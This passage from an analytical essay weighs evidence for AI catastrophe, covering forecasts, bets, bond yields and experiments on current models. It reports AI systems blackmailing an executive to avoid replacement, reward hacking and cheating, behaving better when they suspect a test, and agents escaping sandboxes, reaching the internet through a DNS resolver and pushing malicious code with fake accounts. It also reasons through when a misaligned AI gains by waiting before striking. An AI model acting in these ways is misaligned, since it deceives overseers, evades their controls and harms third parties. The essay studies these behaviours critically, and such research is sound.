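One of the five researchers, Paul Christiano, seems to have become more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November Christiano said AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until safety and security were much better. The sceptics had said it wouldn't affect them at all if these researchers changed their minds.

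The groups were closer about the distant future. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically valuable kinds of mental work. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance, and the median worried participant 40 percent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives miserable. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A sceptic who came to accept the earlier date would also have to reconsider the 0.12 percent estimate, although none of the questions due by 2030 covered this directly.

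The study had only 22 participants, recruited because they disagreed, so its figures describe their disagreement and not expert opinion in general. The order of most of the sceptics' questions changed a lot when Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled the sceptics at random. The evidence that the two sides failed to converge is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the questions.

### Grading a dated scenario

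The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* describes month by month how AI might develop. In the story, AI systems take over most of the programming and then the research at a leading American company, and become superintelligent around the end of 2027. In one of the two endings, the company keeps racing against China, and a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

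AI 2027's forecasts for 2025 included test scores, company revenues and computing power, so anyone could check them. Two of the scenario's writers did so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They concluded that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace on measurable things, and later revised this to about 75 percent. The scenario had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The company was worth $500 billion in October, a level the scenario had predicted for June.

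The overall grade depends on how one combines the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. Counting every prediction separately gives an average of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They graded their descriptive claims more generously, judging that most were on schedule. Some of these were so vague that they were unlikely to be wrong, such as the claim that the first AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

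Even the original prediction was in dispute for one important measure, METR's estimate of the length of programming tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent success. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the AI Futures Project's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on a curve the group had published, which contained an error. A physicist who writes as titotal had pointed out in June 2025 that the curve didn't match the model, in a long critique of how the group reached its dates.

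He also objected to an assumption that the length of the tasks would double faster and faster. In one version of the model, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6, and infinitely many take only 40 months in total. The model therefore has to predict extremely capable AI within a few years, almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, later acknowledged that people strongly disagree about this assumption and that it leads to vastly different forecasts. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

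### The November revision

The group has moved its dates in both directions. By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads it, had a median forecast of late 2029 for AI that fully automates programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved this to mid-2028, and an August update made the forecasts slightly earlier again. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

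Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a METR estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which was five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent.

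Their model's prediction was badly wrong, though the error was that AI moved faster than they expected. They acknowledged this and listed possible explanations without settling on one. One of their new forecasts comes from running the same model and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate. On its own, this would look like rescuing a failed theory, but they also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from about July 2027 to mid-2028.

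The revision still depends heavily on an estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, with the same 80 percent share, AI would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The prediction for 2027 is also harder to check than a test score. Lifland and colleagues define a Superhuman AI Researcher roughly as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so people may disagree in 2028 about whether the prediction came true.

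### Why the pace doesn't settle the outcome

*AI 2027* has two endings that branch from the same series of events. If all of those shared events happened on schedule, that would not favor either ending over the other (the likelihood ratio would be 1). A person can therefore forecast AI's abilities very well and still know little about whether AI will kill us.

The speed of AI progress matters to people whose main reason for optimism is that powerful AI is a long way off. The expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. An expert who accepted these figures and thought slow and rapid progress equally likely would raise her estimate from 6 percent to 10 percent if she became certain that progress was rapid. Her remaining doubts would be about what goals AI would have and whether people could control it.

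The scenario also claims that, before the story splits into two endings, the company's researchers will find evidence that their most advanced AI is working against them. If AI that capable arrives and good tests find no sign of this, that will be evidence against the fatal ending, even if every forecast of revenue and test scores was right. If researchers do find such evidence, people will still have to decide whether it calls for repairing the system or shutting it down, and the two endings diverge at that decision.

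### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets on human extinction ordinarily can't collect after winning, so in January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed on a bet that paid the pessimist in advance. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms of the bet, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.

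In this bet, Yudkowsky gets $100 for a promise to pay $200 if doom has not come by 2030. The chance of doom at which he breaks even depends on what he earns on the $100 over those 13 years. If he only kept up with inflation, it would be 50 percent. If he earned 2 percent a year above inflation, he would have about $129 by the end and would break even with a 35 percent chance of doom. At 5 percent a year, he would have about $189 and break even with a 6 percent chance.

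If the world survives, Yudkowsky has borrowed $100 at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. Many people who don't expect a catastrophe borrow at higher rates on their credit cards. Caplan gets a good return if the world survives and Yudkowsky pays. Two people with quite similar views about AI could therefore agree to this bet. Yudkowsky also joked that he wanted to take advantage of Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets, which would give him a reason to take the pessimist's side whatever he believed.

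We would learn more from larger stakes, but they create new problems. The optimist has to trust the pessimist to keep enough money for 13 years to repay the debt, while the pessimist gains only by spending the money before the predicted catastrophe. An optimist could ask for a house as security, but a pessimist who owns a house could already borrow against it from a bank. If humanity is alive in 2030, Yudkowsky will owe Caplan the money but can still maintain that superintelligence will kill everyone once somebody builds it.

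### What interest rates might reveal

If many people expected the world to end soon, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Lenders would then have to offer savers more, so real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would rise. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this argument in January 2023 to test whether financial markets expect AI to transform or destroy the world. They later developed the argument in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*.

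Consider a person deciding whether to spend a dollar now or lend it for a year. She prefers spending now for three reasons:

- She may simply be impatient. Economists call this time preference and write it as ρ.
- If the economy is growing at a rate g, she expects to be richer next year, when an extra dollar will matter less to her.
- There may be a chance δ that everyone will be dead next year, when the dollar will be worthless.

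How much growth matters depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to her. Under the common assumption of logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. The real interest rate at which she is willing to lend is then:

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g) / (1 − δ)

For small values, the interest rate r is roughly ρ + g + δ, where ρ is time preference, g is economic growth and δ is the annual risk of extinction. With time preference of 1 percent and growth of 2 percent, the rate is about 3 percent. Adding a 2 percent annual risk of extinction raises it to about 5.1 percent. If AI instead made the economy grow by 30 percent a year, the rate would be above 30 percent, so a high rate could mean that investors expected either extinction or very rapid growth. A low rate would suggest that they expected neither.

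Chow and his co-authors concluded from the low long-term interest rates of the time that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether safe or unsafe, in the next few decades. Some evidence supports the theory. They found that countries where people expect faster growth tend to have higher real rates. In 1986 the economist Joel Slemrod reported that Americans tended to save less when the Doomsday Clock, a group of scientists' assessment of the danger of nuclear war, stood closer to midnight.

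The argument implies that if investors are wrong about AI, someone who sees their mistake could profit from it before any catastrophe. If the real yield on a 30-year bond that pays only at maturity rose from 3 to 5 percent, its price would fall by about 44 percent, and someone who had bet against such bonds before other investors grew frightened could collect the gain. This makes the test more informative than Caplan's bet, but it works only if other investors change their minds in time and nothing else pushes rates down meanwhile.

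The test is also insensitive to risks that are small in any one year. The worried group's median estimate in the 2023 study was a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100, or about 0.3 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. Nobody could distinguish a 0.3-point effect from the other influences on interest rates. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent in the next decade would add just over one point to interest rates, which might be noticeable if most investors shared it.

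Real yields on 30-year American government bonds did rise by much more than that, from below zero at the end of 2021 to around 2.5 percent in 2025. But central banks were raising rates to fight inflation and governments were borrowing heavily, so the rise is weak evidence about AI. To isolate the effect of AI, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), they report that long-term yields usually fell and stayed lower for weeks. According to the theory, this means investors either began to expect slower growth in consumption or came to think that extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely.

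That is some evidence that new models hadn't made investors more afraid of extinction, though there were few releases and other news arrived in the same weeks. Rates could also have fallen because people who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more. Their saving would push rates down even if they also thought AI somewhat more likely to kill them. And bond prices can only reflect what investors believe. If investors have no better information about misaligned AI than the superforecasters or the expert panel, bond prices give us only another opinion about the danger, though one on which investors have staked a great deal of money.

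## Experiments on present AI models

Besides using forecasts and bond prices to measure what people believe about AI, researchers can experiment on AI models directly and repeat a test hundreds of times. The results are evidence for or against predictions of catastrophe only if the theory behind those predictions implies something about present models. Yudkowsky and Soares think their theory does, and they cite six cases of bad behaviour to support it.

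### Six cases of bad behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that AI systems "steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness". On this theory, a model would be useful most of the time but would sometimes do things that its makers never wanted. Barnett and colleagues reproduce the six cases from an online appendix to the book:

- Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, resorted to blackmail, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left messages for itself.
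- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had written.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

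Barnett and his co-authors reply that none of this is alien, because Hitler was a real person and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They think a "human drives" theory explains the whole list better, and add that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people.

Both sides can be right, because they compare the theory with different rival views. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with the view that "it's easy to make AIs nice", which they attribute to the AI companies. The six cases count against that view. Barnett and colleagues compare the theory with the view that models pick up human vices from human writing, which the six cases don't count against at all.

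The human-drives theory also has a weakness, which is that almost any misconduct by a model will resemble something human, because people have written about nearly every kind of wickedness. Yudkowsky and Soares do mention stranger behaviour, which appears when someone feeds a model exotic inputs designed to make it misbehave. Barnett and colleagues answer that we have no reason to expect a superintelligence's surroundings to select its inputs in this way. That is only partly convincing, since hackers already look for such inputs and will presumably continue. But a model's response to such an input may reveal little about how it behaves the rest of the time.

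Human-like aims might also be dangerous. A reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum called the argument about alien preferences a red herring, because a single human who became superintelligent would probably have selfish aims that others didn't share. Barnett and his co-authors argue instead that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, should accept AIs that are morally similar to humans. Whether an AI's aims are human-like or alien matters most for the risk of extinction. A tyrant usually wants subjects, so an AI with human vices seems more likely to take permanent control of people than to kill them all, though either would be an existential catastrophe.

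In their comparison with a coworker's homemade cookies, described earlier, Barnett and colleagues ask for specific evidence of a plot, such as a bottle of poison in the coworker's desk. Some of the experiments below are attempts to find similar evidence in AI models.

### What the rival theories predict

At least four hypotheses about present models are worth comparing:

- **Alien aims.** Training leaves models with stable aims unlike human ones, which they pursue when friendliness no longer serves those aims.
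- **Human-like faults.** Models learn people's vices along with their virtues, and some situations bring out the vices.
- **Reliable training.** Developers mostly get the aims they train for, and can remove the remaining faults as they find them.
- **Incoherent error.** Models have no very stable aims, and most of their failures are accidents.

More than one hypothesis could be partly true. The probabilities below illustrate which findings would distinguish the hypotheses. They are invented examples of what someone might assign to each finding before seeing the results, and how they compare matters more than their exact values.

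| Finding | Alien aims | Human-like faults | Reliable training | Incoherent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models are nearly always friendly in ordinary use | 90% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Models often do harm in a staged dilemma | 60% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Learning to cheat leads to other misconduct, unless the trainer permits the cheating | 10% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Failures differ from one run to the next | 20% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
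| The same strange aim appears in many unrelated settings | 40% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

Friendliness in ordinary use has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for any two of the hypotheses, so it barely helps us choose between them. Harmful behavior in a staged dilemma is six times as probable with alien aims as with reliable training, but it doesn't distinguish alien aims from human-like faults. A strange aim that kept reappearing would be eight times as probable with alien aims as with human-like faults, but none of the six cases in the appendix clearly shows one.

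The charge of after-the-fact fitting applies to anyone who chooses such probabilities after seeing the results, whichever theory they favour.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

The first two cases on the list come largely from tests by Anthropic. In June 2025 the company's Aengus Lynch and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers by giving them control of email at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

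Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, criticized this study and others like it in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and researchers were thrilled when she signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed recordings of every session and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. A 16-sign "sentence" of Nim's was a string of repeated demands for an orange.

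Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers may be prompting their subjects too. The blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of achieving its goal, as its designers acknowledged. A model that then chooses blackmail may simply be following the story. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless topic. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver between the two, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity.

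They also found loose definitions. One study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as hacking because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, although it might just have played badly. But they accept the study's main finding for OpenAI's o3, that it tried to rewrite the board position in 74 percent of games. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

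If the story itself suggests blackmail, even a model with well-trained aims might play along. Raising the table's figure for reliable training from 10 to 50 percent would cut the likelihood ratio from 6 to 1.2. The experiment would then be very weak evidence about the model's aims, but it would still be some evidence about the danger of using the model. Summerfield and colleagues liken a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. But an AI with access to a real company's email could send a real threat, whatever role it was playing.

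*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of a prompting method, later ran the blackmail scenario and a corporate-espionage scenario on newer models. Every model clearly refused to commit espionage. In the blackmail scenario, the models refused or hedged, and some answers reached the length limit while the model was apparently still refusing. This is what we would expect if training were reliable, since developers had found a fault and had a year to correct it. But Anthropic had published the scenarios, so newer models may have learned to handle these particular stories without changing much otherwise. The study recommends harder and less public tests.

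### When cheating leads to worse

Developers often train AI models by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for successful work, such as code that passes a set of tests. Sometimes the model finds a way to pass without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2025 Anthropic's Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied what else happens to a model when it learns to reward hack. They used coding tasks from Anthropic's own training and gave the model documents describing ways to cheat.

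Jose and Stastny (2026) summarize the results in *Shallow Beliefs*. Models that learned to cheat went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and try to undermine oversight, although nobody had rewarded them for doing so. The most reliable remedy was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the other misconduct mostly didn't follow.

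Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment independently on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that cheating was rewarded more than honest work. They measured misconduct on unrelated tasks, such as whether an AI trading assistant would frame a colleague to gain more influence. Misconduct rose clearly in training runs where the model learned to cheat and not at all in the others. When the instructions permitted cheating, models that learned to cheat showed about as much misconduct as models that had never cheated.

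This is hard to explain if models simply acquire the behaviour their makers reward, because both cases rewarded the same cheating. It makes more sense if a model has learned from human writing that cheats tend to be bad in other ways, and so acts like a bad character unless the cheating is allowed. The result therefore favours human-like faults over alien aims, by a ratio of four to one using the table's numbers. It is also evidence against the view that training reliably produces the intended aims.

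Another part of Jose and Stastny's study gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support. Before the reward-hacking stage, they trained some models on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The training seemed to work, since the models described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea in related contexts and defended it when challenged. But after learning to cheat, these models behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. Four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where higher scores mean more misconduct, while five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the four highest scores would all come from the runs with documents only 1 time in 126.

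So the models' professed beliefs, which had passed several kinds of test, were misleading about how further training would change the models. This illustrates why Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to a model's friendly statements, but it doesn't show that the models had alien aims. Jose and Stastny also used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views that the models had no earlier reason to connect with it. In that case, later training brought out those views as expected. They think the documents failed in the first case because those documents had to override an existing association.

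Other researchers have found weaker effects. At AISI, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models learned to cheat, but rates of other misconduct were low on every test except the one about framing a colleague. Telling the models to cheat gave the highest average rate of misconduct, which conflicts with Anthropic's result. When a reader asked about this, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports models that cheated without becoming severely misaligned. Cheating can evidently lead to worse behaviour, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

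### Systematic or random errors

An AI that set out to disempower humanity would have to pursue that aim consistently for a long time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the mistakes of capable models look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or more like accidents. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

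error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 7 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same error, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error is from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

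The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Long attempts at a question were also much less consistent than short attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the pattern. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

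Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a mathematical optimum. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

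If that pattern holds, it makes a long, patient plot against humanity less likely. But error-incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 50 and a variance of 50, and a larger one has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 8. Incoherence rises from 50 to 80 percent, even though the larger model has both lower bias and lower variance. Whether a plot could succeed depends on how large the errors are, not on what share of them is random.

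Random mistakes are also compatible with a steady aim, as when a beginner at chess blunders unpredictably but always wants to win. Most of the tasks in the study measured whether models could find a correct answer, so the results are better evidence of competence than of what a model would try to do if it were free to choose. The varying replies about disconnection are more relevant, and they fit incoherent error better than a fixed drive for self-preservation, unless what a chatbot says about itself has little to do with its aims.

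Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objective in their tasks was close to what the developers wanted, which further limits what the study shows. Where the two differ, they worry that systematic error would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model gets better at pursuing whatever its developers rewarded. Reward hacking is an example of this. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that a model will develop a strange goal of its own and pursue it steadily, but much less reason to doubt that it will steadily pursue a badly specified goal.

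### Models that suspect a test

All these experiments are harder to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that recognizes a test may adjust its answers to appear safer than it is, as O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

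A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on the model's choices, using tools that examine its internal workings. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

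Good behaviour in tests can be much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden aims if the model often suspects it is being tested. In a simplified example, a model with hidden aims always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't, while a model without hidden aims always behaves well. If the model with hidden aims never suspected a test, it would pass half of them. Each pass would then be twice as likely to come from a model without hidden aims, and ten independent passes would be 1,024 times as likely. If it suspected 96 percent of tests, it would pass 98 percent of them (0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5), and each pass would be only about 1.02 times as likely to come from a model without hidden aims. It would then take more than 340 independent passes to provide as much evidence as ten did before.

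The real loss is probably smaller, since a model that only considers the possibility of a test may not change its behaviour. Considering that possibility is also not in itself a sign of hidden aims, because a model without them would do the same if it were capable enough to recognise an artificial scenario. The 96 percent figure therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1 for hidden aims, but it weakens the evidence from other results.

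In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was a test. But suspecting a test doesn't always improve behaviour. Something like the reverse happened in July 2026, when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network and left it connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) said the incident caused no real-world harm.

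Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models did similar things. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. That seems right, because a model that can convince itself that its victims are imaginary is dangerous whether or not it has a hidden aim.

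Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they knew they were being evaluated. The improvement fits both explanations, and only a comparison that varies how much a model suspects it is being evaluated, and nothing else, could show which is right.

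Researchers could try to avoid the problem by looking at what models do outside such tests. After four incidents in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others and found none of similar or greater severity, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This is some evidence that such behaviour is rare, but its rate is not four in 481 million, because the transcripts included records from training and many kinds of tests, and a model without internet access had no opportunity to break into anything real. Moreover, in all four incidents, people had told Claude that it was in a simulation.

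### What would count against the theory

Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently count bad behaviour as support for their theory while giving friendliness little weight. Suppose a test would catch a model with hidden aims 20 percent of the time and wrongly flag an innocent one 2 percent of the time. A bad result would then be 10 times as likely from a model with hidden aims as from an innocent one, while a clean result would be about 0.82 times as likely (0.80/0.98). One clean result is therefore weak evidence against hidden aims, but ten independent ones would together be only about 0.13 times as likely, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have to lower their confidence accordingly.

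Tests that are better at finding hidden aims would make clean results more informative. One team could train some models to have a hidden aim, and another could try to identify them. If the second team caught 80 percent of them and wrongly accused 5 percent of normal models, a clean result would be 0.21 times as likely for a model with a hidden aim as for a normal one (0.20/0.95). Someone who had put the probability that a new model had a hidden aim at 50 percent should then lower it to about 17 percent after a clean result. Someone who began at 99 percent would still be at about 95 percent after one clean result, but would reach 48 percent after three independent ones.

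Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with training processes designed to go wrong as one reason to think the company would have noticed severe, pervasive misalignment in its models. But it also lists as a limitation that the models may more often recognize that they are being tested than the company believes. A defender of the doom theory could add that a deliberately planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, and that results from present models may not carry over to a much stronger system.

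Another experiment would more directly test Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that there will be no "simple, predictable relationship" between what developers intend and what motives an AI develops. Researchers could predict, from a model's training alone, how it will behave in unfamiliar situations and after further training. If their predictions were usually right, including about choices that mattered and that the model did not take for a test, this would cast serious doubt on the claim. Jose and Stastny's experiments with artificial documents are a small-scale version of this test, with mixed results.

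It isn't clear that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept either test. In the discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a defender of arguments for AI risk said that the relevant behaviour might not appear until systems were very capable, and that critics dismiss any earlier demonstration as a toy. Both remarks are reasonable, but someone who relies on the first cannot also claim the six cases as strong support, because those cases involve the same early systems.

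Barnett and his co-authors should also commit to what evidence would count against their human-drives theory. They could agree, for instance, that it would be in serious difficulty if researchers found a model pursuing the same aim in many unrelated settings and concealing it when questioned, where no person has ever had that aim.

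## Whether a clear warning would come in time

None of the models in these experiments could have overpowered humanity. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that this limits what anyone can learn from the experiments, the catastrophe itself may be the first decisive evidence for their prediction.

### Before and after

In the passage about two periods of AI development that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between "before" and "after" the central difficulty in aligning a superintelligence. Combined with an idea from Nick Bostrom, the argument runs roughly as follows:

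1. Engineers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to win a conflict with humanity.
2. The same methods must later work on systems strong enough to win.
3. A misaligned system that understands its situation has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough.
4. Good behaviour by weaker systems is therefore poor evidence about stronger ones, and the first clear failure may be one that nobody survives.

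Bostrom called the moment when such a system stops pretending the "treacherous turn". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that an unfriendly AI would cooperate while it was weak, since people would otherwise alter it or shut it down, and would strike without warning once it was strong. He also imagined early self-driving vehicles and military drones causing accidents through poor judgement, and smarter versions causing fewer. After years of this, people wrongly conclude that smarter AI is safer, because that has been true of every system they have seen.

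Safety methods could also fail after the gap without any deception. For example, a method that relies on people to check an AI's work may stop working when the work becomes too difficult for them to check.

The methods must work the first time on a system that could win, but that doesn't mean they will fail. The first atomic bomb worked. Its designers had a good theory of fission and had tested many of the parts, though bomb designers later made a serious mistake in the Castle Bravo test. Nobody has a theory of AI motives as good as the first designers' theory of fission, so there is less reason to expect the AI methods to work the first time.

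Waiting would also be risky for a misaligned AI, because its makers may retrain it or replace it with a model that has other aims. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of winning if it acts today. If it thinks waiting gives it only a 5 percent chance, it does better to act now, and nine times out of ten it will fail and people will have a warning. But if it expects later models to share its aims, it might put the chance of success by waiting at 40 percent, and then it does better to behave well for now. If there were several AIs with conflicting aims, each would have less reason to wait, since another might win first.

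### Dangerous but beatable

Barnett and his co-authors expect intermediate stages in which people can fix problems, because most technologies develop gradually. They compare an AI at such a stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not easily take over the world. The AI could resist control in some circumstances but not in others.

They make the same point with genetic engineering. If people used it to raise human intelligence over many generations, the enhanced humans could eventually defeat everyone else. It would still be wrong to say that humanity had only one try at making the technology safe.

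Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection about gradual progress with an analogy to enslaved dragons. They say it hardly matters how slowly the dragons grow up, because the mature ones "will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues point out that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help. They prefer evidence from language models, which became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and patched them.

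That record is real, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the two views, because Bostrom's story also begins with years of steady improvement. The comparison with Microsoft has a weakness too, because courts, rival companies and employees who would refuse to take part in a massacre all limit what Microsoft can do, and an AI would not need employees. With genetic engineering, each generation of enhanced humans would take about twenty years to grow up, which leaves people plenty of time to reconsider.

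Barnett and colleagues are probably right that AI will pass through a stage where it has, say, a 10 or 30 percent chance of winning. But that doesn't guarantee that AIs at this stage will try, or that the stage will last long enough for people to learn from it. In 2026 several companies had incidents that bear on both questions.

### The escapes at OpenAI

In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them off outside networks. Hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to stop it. The company paused some training for two weeks and announced stronger protections on 18 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical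 capabilities*, OpenAI added that its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold.

On 20 September another agent reached the live internet while working on a search task that used a stored copy of the web. It found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the addresses of websites. OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that this argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

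The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept going for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training and testing of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with the live internet blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

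These incidents fit what Barnett and colleagues expected, since the agents misbehaved while people could still stop them. This is some evidence that the agents were not hiding a plan until they were strong enough to win. The incidents are much weaker evidence about later models, because Bostrom also expected clumsy failures to come before patient deception, and an agent that breaks a network rule to finish a search may have no long-term aim to hide.

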